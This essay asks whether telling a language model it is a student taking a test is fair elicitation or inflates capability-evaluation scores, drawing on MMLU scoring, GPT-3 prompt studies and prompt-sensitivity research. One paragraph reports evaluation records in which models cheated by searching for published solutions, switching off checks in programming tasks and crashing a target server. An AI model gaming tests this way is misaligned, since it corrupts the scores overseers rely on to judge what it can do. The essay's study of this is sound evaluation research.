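# Telling a Language Model It Is a Student Taking a Test: Legitimate Elicitation or Cheating on Capability Evaluations?

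## The student prompt and what capability evaluations try to measure

A capability evaluation is a test meant to show what an AI system can do. For a language model, which takes in text and produces more text, the test is often a set of exam questions, and the score is the percentage the model gets right. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and lawmakers have started to rely on them. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) notes that the European Union's AI Act includes benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) in several of its key provisions.

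A score depends on the model, but also on the prompt, the text that the evaluator sends along with each question. Here is an invented item, meaning one question of a test with its answer options:

> How many whole numbers are there from 30 to 90, counting both ends?
>
> A. 59  B. 60  C. 61  D. 62
>
> Answer:

And here is the same item with one sentence in front:

> You are a student sitting a multiple-choice test.
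>
> How many whole numbers are there from 30 to 90, counting both ends?
>
> A. 59  B. 60  C. 61  D. 62
>
> Answer:

The correct option is C both times, and the added sentence doesn't help anyone count. An evaluator who uses this student framing puts the same words before every question, whether the subject is arithmetic or contract law, and those words don't reveal the answer or rule out any option. The score may still change. Suppose a model gets 70 percent of a test right with the bare prompt and 73 percent with the student framing (the figures are made up). It is unclear which number describes what the model can do, or whether an evaluator who reports 73 has measured the model better or helped it cheat.

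Evaluators use prompts that give the model a role. *Alvorada-Bench* (Godoy, 2025) tested twenty models on 4,515 questions from Brazilian university entrance exams and asked each question three times: with a plain prompt, with a role-playing prompt, and with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

### How a multiple-choice benchmark produces a score

A multiple-choice item consists of a question, one correct option and some plausible wrong ones. In *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) trace the format to a 1914 reading test for Kansas schoolchildren. By their count, it now makes up 32 percent of the tasks in HELM, Stanford's collection of benchmarks, and 79 percent of those on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face. The format is popular because a program can mark it, but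 a model can sometimes find the right option without knowing the answer.

MMLU, short for Massive Multitask Language Understanding, is the clearest historical example of how a capability evaluation works. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) describes 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, which graduate and undergraduate students collected from free online sources. The test itself uses 14,080 of them, and random guessing scores 25 percent. MMLU no longer tells strong models apart very well. OpenAI's *simple-evals*, a public library of testing code, lists 93.3 percent for the company's o3 model at its high setting, and Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* counts MMLU among the tests on which models now reach the human baseline.

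To run such a test, an evaluator writes a template, a fixed text with a gap where a program inserts each item. The MMLU template opens with the header "The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about [subject]." The item follows, and the prompt ends with the word "Answer:". The original MMLU prompt therefore already includes the question format and the subject. The student sentence adds a role and the idea of an exam, but it does not name the subject.

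A zero-shot prompt gives the test item straight after the header, while a few-shot prompt first shows some solved items, up to five from the same subject in the case of MMLU. Hendrycks and colleagues tried both on the largest version of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. It scored about 37.7 percent zero-shot and 43.9 percent few-shot, a gain of some six points on the same questions. Five solved items give a model much more information than a sentence about a student, so this gain is a poor guide to the effect of the student framing. But it does show that even the first published MMLU scores depended on the prompt as well as the model.

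The evaluator must then read an answer off the model, and there is more than one way to do it. A language model works by assigning a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The original MMLU code looks only at the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and takes the highest. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* illustrates a side effect: a model whose likeliest next word is "Zygote", which is no option at all, still earns the point if the correct letter ranks above the other three. The HELM code instead lets the model write its answer and checks the text against the correct letter, so "Zygote" scores nothing. A testing library from the research group EleutherAI, the Harness, used to compare the probabilities of the complete options, letter and wording together. Hugging Face ran all three programs on the same models, with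 these results in percent:

| Model | Original code | HELM | Harness (January 2023 version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

Under the Harness, LLaMA-65B lost about 15 points and fell behind Falcon-40B, while GPT-NeoX-20B, which had scored close to chance, gained seven. The Harness prompt also lacked the MMLU header, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the wording from that of the scoring rule. The Harness developers later changed their code to match the original. Hugging Face was unsure which program was best. Choosing the one with the highest average score, to "unlock" as much ability as possible, would favour the original code, but looking only at the four answer letters limits the model's options and perhaps helps weak models too much. The argument over the student framing is similarly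 about whether a method that raises scores reveals ability or gives the model too much help.

These differences made published scores hard to compare. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) reports that most developers did not say they had used an open-source testing framework for MMLU, and that some had tested private versions of their models. Stanford therefore retested the major models with simple, standardized prompts.

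Prompts still vary on newer tests, though the effect on scores seems smaller. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* lists the templates that four popular libraries use for GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions. All four are different. Two begin by stating that the question is multiple choice, and none mentions a student. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and the temperature (how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words) for OpenAI's gpt-oss, the average score ranged from 74 to 80 percent. With so few questions, these differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of one unchanged set-up varied about as much. The three points in the invented example above would be about six questions on this test, a difference that could easily be chance.

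### Models that continue text and models that follow instructions

The reason a student prompt might affect a model's answers depends on the kind of model. A base model, such as the original GPT-3, is trained only to predict what comes next in a vast body of documents. Given an exam question, it produces a plausible continuation, which could be the right answer, a wrong answer like one in a careless forum post, or another question.

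In a blog post, Ingebretsen suggests that a model's MMLU score may not show what it knows, because the model may be simulating a student, a teacher, the answer key or a helpful assistant answering the question. He adds that the real categories are probably much stranger, and he labels his thoughts on how they vary between models speculation. If he is even roughly right, the student framing is an odd way to inflate a base model's score. Students make more mistakes than answer keys, so a model that faithfully imitates a student could score lower than it would with the bare prompt.

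An instruction-trained model, such as those behind chat products, has been further trained on requests paired with good responses, so that it does what the prompt asks instead of merely continuing it. These models need less scene-setting, and OpenAI regards few-shot examples and role-playing prompts (such as telling the model it is an expert programmer) as carryovers from testing base models and models that were worse at following instructions. In its own library, OpenAI prefers a plain request to solve the problem, with room for the model to reason in writing before it answers. The company believes this better reflects how models perform in realistic use, but it gives no comparison of prompts to support that belief.

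Even a prompt that looks plain often contains more than the question. For GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and several other models, OpenAI ran the tests with the system message "You are a helpful assistant," a standing instruction that comes before the question. That sentence also assigns a role, is the same for every item and contains nothing about the subject. Anyone who objects to "student" because it gives the model a role would seem to need to explain why "assistant" is different. One possible explanation is that people who use a chat product usually encounter the model as an assistant and rarely as an examinee.

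### Capability and default behaviour

Carro and colleagues define capability evaluations as concerning what systems "can and cannot do". An evaluator, however, observes only what a model did under one prompt and one set of conditions. A model's default behaviour, meaning what it does when the prompt doesn't specify how to respond, can fall short of its capability for mundane reasons. For example, a model that can count from 30 to 90 might respond to the item above with a paragraph on the ambiguity of the word "from" and never give a letter, so the marking program would record an error. Adding a line to the prompt that asks for a single letter would recover the point without improving the model's ability to count.

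Elicitation is choosing prompts, tools or training so that a model shows an ability it already has. Under-elicitation is failing to do this well enough, so the model scores lower than it could.

A standard equation from educational testing helps to show what is in dispute. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from a model in which the probability of a correct answer is

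$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here θ is the capability of the test taker, b is the difficulty of the item, and a sets how sharply success rises as capability passes difficulty. The chance of success always rises with capability and is one half when θ equals b. The equation has no term for the prompt, so an evaluator who sees the score rise under the student framing has to explain the gain in another way. Perhaps the framing made the items easier, which lowers b and looks like help. Perhaps the bare prompt gave too low an estimate of θ, which is under-elicitation. Or perhaps the framing changed some trait of the model that affects scores, other than the capability in question.

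Romero-Alvarado and colleagues put such traits in a separate category, which they call propensities, meaning systematic tendencies to behave in a certain way. In their account, a model can do worse on a task because it has too much of a propensity as well as too little. One of the four they measured is the tendency to make claims about things one does not know rather than prudently stay silent. On an exam with no penalty for wrong answers, a blind guess among four options earns a quarter of a point on average, while "I am not sure" earns zero. A prompt that made a cautious model guess would therefore raise its score without changing its knowledge.

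The researchers pushed models from six families toward one end or the other of each tendency and measured both the shift and its effect on task performance. Capabilities and tendencies together predicted success better than either alone. The researchers wrote easy questions so that ability would not limit the results. The experiment is therefore good evidence that tendencies can change scores, but weak evidence of how much they would change them on a hard exam.

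To find out how much capability default behaviour hides, Ingebretsen suggests comparing the best score any method can get from a model with the score from simply asking, and checking whether the ratio holds steady across large and small models. If it does, plain prompts would rank models correctly even though they understate all of them. A varying ratio would mean that plain prompts penalize some models more than others.

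### Two meanings of cheating

The word "cheating" is used both for an evaluator who gives the model help that the test is supposed to exclude and for a model that exploits a loophole in the task. Hamin and Edelman, writing in late 2025 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, describe cases of the second kind from the center's own records. Models searched the internet for published solutions to hacking exercises, switched off the checks in programming tasks, and crashed a server that they were supposed to break into through a specific flaw. In at least 4.8 percent of the logs from one internal benchmark, the model succeeded by cheating. Their definition of cheating is based on the gap between what the evaluator meant to measure and what the task rewards.

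A model exploits nothing when it answers a question after being told "You are a student sitting a multiple-choice test." Any accusation of cheating applies to the evaluator, who chose that prompt and reported the score.

One view is that the student prompt is not cheating, because it only brings out an ability the model already has and gives it no information about any question. The opposing view is that the prompt inflates the score, because the extra points come from a response to exam conditions rather than a greater command of the subject. A third view is that the same score can be fair evidence for one claim and misleading evidence for another, so no one can judge the prompt until the evaluator says what the score is for.

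## The case that the framing is legitimate elicitation

The argument that the student prompt only brings out an existing ability draws on several writers, many of whom were arguing about GPT-3 in 2020 or soon after. None of them was defending this prompt in particular, and some of their evidence supports the argument much better than the rest.

### Text that many kinds of author could have written

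A base model learns to predict documents written by many different people. Reynolds and McDonell (2021) argue in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* that its probabilities cover all the ways anyone might continue a page, so GPT-3 resembles "a superposition of authors" more than any single writer. In *GPT 3* (2020), Gwern Branwen suggests imagining that a stranger has emailed you the prompt with no explanation. You might take it for a joke, a troll or spam, and the model has no more context than you do.

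A bare exam question leaves the author open in the same way. If the possible authors differ in accuracy, the model's chance of a correct answer is a weighted average over them:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid q, c) = \sum_a P(a \mid q, c)\, P(\text{correct} \mid q, a)$$

Here q is the question, c is the context around it, and a is a kind of author, such as a careless forum poster or the writer of an answer key. The first factor is the weight the model gives that author, given the question and context. The second is how often that author would get the question right.

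The argument depends on the assumption that the context c appears only in the first factor. A prompt that leaked the answer would change the second factor too, because even the careless forum poster would then be right. If the student sentence leaks nothing, it can only move weight from some authors to others.

The table illustrates this with invented numbers for three authors. The last column describes a different model that already leans heavily towards the answer key when given a bare prompt.

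| Author | Accuracy | Weight, bare prompt | Weight, student framing | Weight, second model, bare prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless forum poster | 50% | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Student | 70% | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.15 |
| Answer key | 95% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.80 |
| Expected score | | 65% | 70.5% | 89% |

For the first model, the bare prompt gives 25 + 21 + 19 = 65 percent and the student framing gives 5 + 56 + 9.5 = 70.5 percent. Each author is as accurate as before. The framing gains 5.5 points by moving weight away from the careless poster, and it would have gained more if it had not also moved some weight away from the answer key.

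A weighted average cannot be higher than its largest component, so a framing that only shifts weights cannot push this model above 95 percent, the accuracy of its best author. This seems to be the most persuasive part of the argument. If its assumption holds, a framing cannot produce a score that was out of the model's reach, and 70.5 percent still understates what the model can do.

The student sentence is risky because it could lower a model's score. The second model scores 89 percent with no framing, but if the student sentence gave it the same weights as the first model, it would score 70.5 percent. Instruction training may well have moved today's chat models towards the second model's pattern.

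The weights are also a weakness of the account. An evaluator sees the final score but not the weights, so the formula can fit a rise, a fall or no change after the fact. It does imply that framing should matter only where the authors differ in accuracy, because shifting the weights changes nothing on a question they would all get right.

Reynolds and McDonell tested how much wording matters by having two of the smaller GPT-3 models translate French into English. They measured quality with BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches one by a human. These are their results:

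| Prompt | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format, no examples | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's format, ten solved examples | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Only the labels "French:" and "English:" | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| A "masterful French translator" | 26.5 | 32.9 |

The last prompt is a one-line story in which the translator "flawlessly translates" the phrase. It contains no French vocabulary or grammar, yet it beat ten solved examples on both models. Reynolds and McDonell conclude that the models could already translate, and that examples mostly help the models locate a task they have learned.

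That conclusion fits the elicitation view, but the experiment covers a single task. The plain labels also did as well as the masterful translator on the larger model, so the character itself may have contributed little. OpenAI had reported higher scores with 64 examples, 36.4 and 38.3, which Reynolds and McDonell could not try to reproduce because their access was limited. But adding one solved example to the plain labels lowered the larger model's score from 33.3 to 27.6, apparently because the model treated the example as part of a continuing story.

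Reynolds and McDonell also recommend staging a conversation between a teacher and a student when the user wants a thorough explanation in simple terms. The familiar situation implies many qualities that would take much longer to spell out. This is close to the student framing, except that they want the model to have the teacher's qualities.

Other wording that doesn't reveal the answer can also greatly affect accuracy. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) inserted 50 expressions of certainty, doubt or evidence into questions, such as "I'm sure it's" and "Wikipedia says it's", and found that accuracy varied by more than 80 percent. This supports the claim that models respond to clues about who is speaking, but it weakens the case for treating the score under one particular wording as the model's ability.

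### What human test-takers already know

A person in an exam hall knows that the questions have correct answers and that the examiner wants them. Nobody considers this knowledge cheating. On the elicitation view, telling a model that it is a student taking a test gives it some of the context that people get from being in the exam hall.

A disagreement about grammar shows how much such context can matter. If a sentence begins "The actors that the boy behind the daughters" and the next word must be either "interrupt" or "interrupts", the correct choice is "interrupts", because the boy is the one interrupting. The choice is hard because "boy" has a plural noun on either side of it. Lakretz and colleagues tested people and language models on sentences like this, and the models did worse than chance on this pattern, which was the hardest.

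In *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?* (2024), Lampinen pointed out that the people and the models had taken very different tests. The people began each session with 40 training trials that covered every type of sentence, with feedback after each one. They also knew they were in an experiment and presumably understood that the experimenter wanted correct answers. The models saw only the beginning of a sentence. Lampinen compared this to shouting a question at a stranger in the street.

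To bring the conditions closer together, Lampinen put a short prompt before each item and ran the test on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter base model from Google DeepMind. The prompt listed two or eight correct sentences, such as "The chairs that the professor buys are uncomfortable." The sentences shared no nouns, verbs or prepositions with the test, and none of them followed the hardest pattern. The model's answer was the verb form to which it gave the higher probability.

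Without a prompt, Chinchilla chose wrongly 91.8 percent of the time on the hardest pattern. With two sentences in the prompt, the error rate fell to 19.2 percent, and with eight it fell to 15.8 percent. (A caption lists all the eight-sentence error rates as under 10 percent, which does not match the paper's table.) With only two sentences, Chinchilla made fewer errors than the trained people in every condition. A model one tenth the size also outperformed them with the same prompts.

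To test whether the prompt's eight sentences had taught Chinchilla about nested clauses, Lampinen replaced them with sentences that had no nesting, such as "The dogs eat meat by the bushes." Chinchilla's error rate on the hardest pattern rose somewhat but stayed well below the human one. Lampinen concludes that the prompt mainly signals a context of grammatical sentences with several nouns and verbs. A prompt without nesting is unlikely to have taught Chinchilla to handle nested clauses, so the result is good evidence that the unprompted test had badly understated what the model could do.

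The prompt made the most difference on the hard patterns. Lampinen's tentative explanation resembles the sum over authors, but it sums over possible contexts instead and adds a term for bias, a standing preference for one response over another. When the model is confident about the context, the bias hardly matters. On a hard item with no prompt, the model may be less confident, and the bias may decide the answer. If this is right, framing effects on exams should also be larger on harder questions.

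The comparison with people is less exact than the comparison between prompts, because the people worked in Italian and marked grammatical violations, while the models worked in English and chose verbs. Lampinen also reanalysed the human data and found that people got the hardest pattern wrong 53.7 percent of the time when they first met it after training, about the rate expected from guessing. People may have needed practice with the task too, but 55 people seeing the pattern five times each is too little data to tell.

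Lampinen also tried prompts much closer to a student framing than example sentences are. Telling Chinchilla that it was about to take part in a language comprehension study, and asking for careful completions with correct grammar, barely changed the results. Presenting the sentences as examples from Noam Chomsky, "the renowned linguist", reduced errors in every condition, though Chinchilla remained worse than chance on the hardest pattern. A third prompt described the study again, but with the longer sentence structure of the Chomsky prompt and a mention of researchers at MIT. Its results fell between those of the other two, so part of the Chomsky effect probably came from the complexity of the sentence rather than from the expert.

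This is a problem for anyone defending the student sentence, because the most similar prompt, "you are about to take part in a study", had almost no effect. One explanation, under the author model, is that study participants, unlike linguists, are not especially good at grammar. But students are not especially reliable either. On this evidence, an evaluator trying to elicit a base model's ability should probably name an expert or show some examples. Lampinen thinks instruction-trained models might benefit more from instructions, but did not test any such models.

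Critics may object that human instructions are fixed before the test begins, while an evaluator can rewrite a model's prompt until the score goes up. Lampinen replies that experimenters often develop human instructions through pilot studies, revising them until participants understand the task. Where they have done so, a fair comparison might require some tuning of the model's prompt too. This seems right, but researchers run pilots before the main study, so the analogy supports tuning a prompt on practice questions, not on the questions that produce the reported score. The objection also does not apply to an evaluator who writes one student sentence in advance and keeps it regardless of the score.

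Misunderstanding the task hurts a model's performance more than not recognizing that it is taking a test. In *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, Hu and Lewis (2024) studied the n-back task, in which the test-taker sees letters one at a time and must say whether each matches the letter n steps earlier. Earlier researchers had taken GPT-3.5's poor results for n = 2 and n = 3 as a sign of limited working memory. Hu and Lewis examined which letters the models were retrieving and found that Qwen 1.5 14B, the weakest model they examined in detail, consistently gave answers for the 1-back task when instructed to do the 2-back task. They note that such errors in a person would suggest a misunderstanding.

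Hu and Lewis then compared instructions alone with instructions plus a worked demonstration. Llama 3.1 70B favoured the correct task from the instructions alone. Gemma 2 27B favoured the correct task only after the demonstration, and it drifted back to the 1-back task as its errors accumulated. The demonstration was not enough for Qwen, which failed to produce two correct answers in a row within ten attempts even with corrections after each reply. Better context therefore revealed an ability in Gemma that it could not give Qwen, as the elicitation view would predict. One could reply that understanding instructions is a capability too, in which case Qwen's low score accurately measured that capability but was labelled as a measure of a different one.

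Unlike a demonstration, the student sentence doesn't show the model how to do the task, and four lettered options followed by "Answer:" already look much like an exam. The parity argument therefore also depends on the claim that knowing one is taking a test improves performance even when the task is obvious.

That claim needs evidence about people as well as models. In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) asked online workers and several models whether one sentence followed from another, but sometimes replaced the instructions with an irrelevant remark. When the remark was a complaint about Middle English inflections, people still scored 0.79 out of 1, and four models scored between 0.67 and 0.83. People seem to fall back on the obvious task when nobody tells them what to do.

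Webson and colleagues paid their participants a base fee and ten cents for every correct answer, so even the people with useless instructions knew that right answers existed and that someone was counting them. This gave them the equivalent of the student sentence throughout. Their results may seem to suggest that test-takers don't need any framing, but the experiment cannot show how they would have done without it. Its main lesson is that researchers should measure what people do under matching conditions before they call a test of a model unfair.

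### What a failure proves

Much of the modern argument about prompts began with Lacker's *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020). Lacker used a prompt that OpenAI recommended, which consisted of five factual questions with correct answers. GPT-3 then did well on trivia, but it also gave answers to nonsense questions, replying that the sun has one eye and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. Lacker concluded that GPT-3 was not quite able to say that a question was nonsense or that it did not have the answer. He added that its behaviour could change drastically with the prompt, and that his own prompt contained no nonsense questions.

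Nick Cammarata of OpenAI replied on Twitter that GPT-3 was not trying to be right but "trying to complete what it thinks the AI would do". He opened the prompt with a line describing a conversation with "a brilliant AI" that answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense ones, and he added two examples of nonsense questions. GPT-3 then began to reject questions like those it had answered for Lacker.

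Sabeti's *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* tested this on more questions, with more examples in the prompt. GPT-3 correctly identified 14 of 15 nonsense questions and 29 of 36 sensible ones. The 29 include "How does a computer hard drive work?", which GPT-3 at first rejected. Sabeti noticed that every example beginning with "How" was nonsense, so he added two sensible "How" questions to the prompt, tried again and counted the item as correct. He also turned some of the nonsense examples into eight similar but sensible questions, which he left out of the totals. GPT-3 rejected six of them, including "How do you spackle a wall?"

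These results show that GPT-3 could separate sense from nonsense far better than Lacker's transcript had suggested, though it relied partly on superficial resemblance to the examples. They are weaker evidence about the effect of role framing. Cammarata's prompt called the AI brilliant, but it also gave a rule, a ready-made reply and worked examples, and any of these could account for most of the improvement.

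Branwen summarized the lesson in a slogan: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." A commenter quoted it on 18 July 2020 in the MetaFilter thread *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020). Branwen compares sampling to an IQ test, on which a child who is frightened, bored or angry with the psychologist can easily get a low score, but it is hard for anyone to get a high score by accident. Another early user advised people to make sure they were talking to a "smart" instance of GPT-3, and reported very coherent conversations after rerunning about one input in every four or five.

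Branwen applied the same standard to critics of GPT-3. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis had looked for failures through AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on a modified version of the model. According to Branwen, when the researcher Douglas Summers-Stay tried the questions the game had failed on GPT-3 itself, it solved half of them. In *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, Marcus and Davis published 157 tests that Summers-Stay ran for them in August 2020 because, they said, OpenAI had refused them access.

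Summers-Stay ran nearly all of these tests at two settings, one of which was temperature zero, where the model always gives its most probable answer. A commenter in the forum discussion *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* pointed out that this setting can itself cause failures. If the most probable continuation of a prompt is wrong, the model will give that wrong answer every time, even if drawing several answers and ranking them would nearly always find the right one.

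Saying that a model can do something means that it succeeds under at least one acceptable prompt, so a single such success establishes the claim, while a failure rules out only the prompt that was used. By this reasoning, if we take the invented scores of 70 percent with the bare prompt and 73 percent with the student framing, 73 is the better estimate of capability and 70 is an underestimate.

The word "acceptable" has to exclude prompts that contain the answer, or every model would count as capable of everything. Success must also reflect more than luck. A model that guesses at random on a four-option question has a 94 percent chance of being right at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.75¹⁰), so one correct answer after many attempts is almost no evidence of capability. A high score on hundreds of different questions, with one attempt at each, is hard to get by guessing.

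A harder problem is that the argument seems to make it impossible to show that a model lacks an ability, since there is always another prompt to try. Linguists have had a similar dispute over the distinction between a speaker's underlying competence and actual performance. As Lampinen notes, critics have complained that no evidence could refute a claim about competence.

Davis (2022), though a sceptic, made progress by changing the prompt. He suspected that "yo be real" prompts led GPT-3 to separate ordinary questions from unusual ones rather than sense from nonsense, so he wrote a more generous prompt that gave examples and allowed "I don't know" as a third reply. GPT-3 replied "I don't know" when he asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. It tried to answer seven questions and got five right. From this very small sample, Davis judged that GPT-3 was sorting the three kinds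 of question better than chance but was "certainly not reliable".

In a test like this, each serious attempt that fails makes a hidden ability less likely, but doesn't prove that no better prompt exists. Branwen similarly considers that a model may be incapable of something only after ruling out a bad prompt, bad settings and a few known technical faults.

An evaluator who accepts this reasoning has no special reason to prefer the student sentence. For the second model in the table of authors, the student framing would cause under-elicitation, so the evaluator should leave it out.

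## The case that the framing inflates scores

Critics of preambles like "You are a student sitting a multiple-choice test" object to what evaluators conclude from the higher score. They rarely claim that the preamble leaks answers. Many of their arguments come from a dispute about GPT-3, in which both sides made mistakes that an evaluator could still make today.

### The GPT-3 tests and the retests

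Marcus and Davis gave GPT-3 the openings of short stories and judged how it continued them. In one story, you pour yourself cranberry juice, absentmindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice, and drink it, unable to smell anything because of a cold. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In their 157 tests in August 2020, they counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers.

They called these totals "essentially meaningless". They had designed the examples to be hard, tried them first on AI Dungeon, and dropped those that the game continued sensibly, without recording how many they dropped. They said the tests were not a representative sample of anything, so the 45 percent failure rate does not estimate how often GPT-3 lacked common sense.

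Some of the successes are doubtful too. In other versions of the juice story, which used bleach, suntan lotion and lubricant, GPT-3 at temperature zero wrote all three times that the drinker ended up in hospital. Marcus and Davis marked each answer a success, but a program that ended every such story in disaster would have done equally well.

In 2022, Alexander, in *My Bet*, ran six of the published failures through a newer version of GPT-3 and scored it 4.5 out of 6. He argued that each flaw Marcus found tended to disappear within a year or two. Davis complained that Alexander had retested only what the old version got wrong, so he could detect improvement but not deterioration. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, therefore reran almost the whole set, this time at one setting:

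| Year | Tests | Success | Failure | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 157 | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| 2022 | 80 | 50% | 40% | 10% |

They found fewer bizarre answers, but some answers had gotten worse. When asked how many frogs are on a log after two of six leave and three join, GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020 but answered five in 2022. With only 80 tests, a gain of five points could easily be due to chance.

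Simple arithmetic illustrates Davis's complaint. A model with an even chance of getting each of 80 questions right will fail about 40 on the first run. If someone retests only those 40, the same model will get about 20 right, and nobody will see the 20 or so new failures that retesting the other questions would have produced. Such a model would get three of Alexander's six right on average, so his 4.5 is weak evidence of progress.

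The same bias affects an evaluator who rewords only the questions that a model got wrong, because the score can then only go up. The student framing doesn't have this problem, since it goes in front of every question and can lower the score as well as raise it.

*GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, a 2023 forum post, reports that GPT-4 handled all 15 prompts in Alexander's essay. Commenters suspected that such famous examples had entered the training data, though one who reworded a couple of them found that GPT-4 did just as well. A 2022 blog post, *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?*, raises a similar suspicion in its title and reports that rerunning some old prompts gave better answers.

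### Reliability and ordinary users

Marcus and Davis expected defenders to say that better wording would get the right answers, and they gave an example. In MIT Technology Review's *GPT-3, Bloviator*, they turned the juice story into a multiple-choice question. They first explained that some actions have serious consequences while others are perfectly fine, then offered two options, a dangerous mixture and a safe one. GPT-3 correctly chose the safe one.

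They objected that a user has "no way of knowing in advance which formulations will or won't" work. Someone who wants advice about a drink doesn't benefit from an ability that appears only after a preamble they would never have typed. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) also treats sensitivity to wording as a problem for users, who have to write their own prompts.

Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, called the lack of stability the core problem and doubted that general-purpose preambles would fix it. "Let's think step by step" had just become famous for raising GPT-3's benchmark scores, but Davis got a wrong answer with it on his first try. When he asked when Sally's cow, which died yesterday, would be alive again, GPT-3 reasoned that it would be alive in nine months.

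The best reply is that being unable to do something differs from doing it unreliably. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) illustrates this with an invented model that tries ten tasks four times each. At first it solves nine tasks on every attempt and the tenth on none. It could then get worse in two ways:

| | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved every time |
|---|---|---|
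| Starting point | 90% | 90% |
| Loss of capability | 60% | 60% |
| Loss of reliability | 90% | 0% |

An average over all attempts can hide the difference. If the unreliable model succeeded on 24 of its 40 attempts, it would average 60 percent, the same as the model that had lost three tasks altogether. Similarly, a model that counts correctly only after the student sentence is unreliable, and its users have reason to complain, but the higher score still reflects a real ability. Users may not need to type the sentence themselves, because a company can put it in the system message once, as OpenAI did with "You are a helpful assistant" when it tested its models.

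Models may also be less unstable than critics suppose. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with twelve wordings per benchmark. When they scored multiple-choice answers by the probabilities of the options, the accuracy of Google's small Gemma-2 model on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, ranged from 25 to 90 percent. When a second language model read the written answers and judged whether they were right, the standard deviation across wordings fell from 28 percentage points to half a point. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points under the second method, which is impossible with so small a deviation. A range of 1.7 would fit.)

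Most of the apparent unreliability on that test therefore came from the marking. Verdicts were less consistent on harder questions. When people checked Gemma-2's answers to 50 questions from GPQA-Diamond, only 52 percent of the questions got the same verdict, right or wrong, under all twelve wordings. Some of this inconsistency may come from a small model guessing on questions too hard for it. The wordings were paraphrases with different answer formats, so the experiment does not show how assigning the model a role would affect its answers.

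Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, still describe dramatic swings from trivial changes in wording. Across 50 open models, they found that larger models and models further trained on example responses were less sensitive, though they measured changes in how parts of the prompt combine to affect the output, not changes in accuracy. The reliability objection was probably stronger against GPT-3 in 2020 than it is against a large chat model today.

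### The evaluator's share of the score

Choosing the preamble required human knowledge. When Marcus and Davis wrote the multiple-choice version, they had already seen GPT-3 continue the story with the drinker's death. Their introduction drew attention to whether mixtures are dangerous, the point GPT-3 had missed. They also replaced the open-ended story with two options, so a random guess would be right half the time. Any credit for GPT-3's answer should therefore be shared with the people who narrowed the question.

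Testing GPT-3 on the version with bleach would have been a useful check. If it had also answered that the bleach mixture was safe, its answer about grape juice would have shown only a bias toward the second option. The article doesn't report this test, so the example is poor evidence for either side.

This objection is much weaker when the evaluator fixes the student sentence before seeing any answers, because the evaluator can't have tailored it to the model's mistakes. Summers-Stay, who ran the 2020 tests, compared GPT-3 to an improv actor who never breaks character and fakes whatever he doesn't know. MIT Technology Review printed the comparison as a warning. The warning is fair, but giving a model the role of a student doesn't give it knowledge it lacks.

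An evaluator who tries twenty preambles and keeps the best one contributes more to the score than one who tries a single preamble, and some of that contribution is luck. Testing the chosen preamble on new questions shows how much the evaluator contributed. If the gain persists, it does not come from the evaluator's knowledge of particular items. The objection that every score belongs jointly to a model and a prompt writer also applies to the bare prompt, since a person wrote that too.

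### Rewording after each failure

Critics also object that a claim of ability is untestable if its defenders can always try another wording. In an example from Alexander's essay, Marcus had written a prompt saying that he left his keys at a pub and went home, which broke off just before saying where the keys were now. The newer GPT-3 continued "in my purse". Alexander thought the word "now" suggested that the keys had moved, so he asked where someone's keys would be the next morning, and GPT-3 answered "gone". When he asked a direct question, using "Q:" and "A:" labels, it replied that the keys were on the table in the bar.

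Alexander's defence was that nobody had told GPT-3 to treat the sentence as a logic problem. This is reasonable for the first wording, which reads like part of a story. The defence would be more convincing if he had chosen the question format in advance and used it for every prompt, including those GPT-3 had already continued correctly.

A forum exchange about GPT-3 raised the same issue. One commenter proposed questions for which the literal answer and the sensible advice differ, such as "Can you pat a wild grizzly bear?" and "Can you discriminate among job candidates on the basis of their race?" Another replied that this was the wrong way to ask and changed "can you" to "is it possible to". GPT-3 got the bear question right in two of ten attempts. With an added instruction to consider only logical possibility, it got the job candidate question right four times out of five but the bear question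 wrong all ten times.

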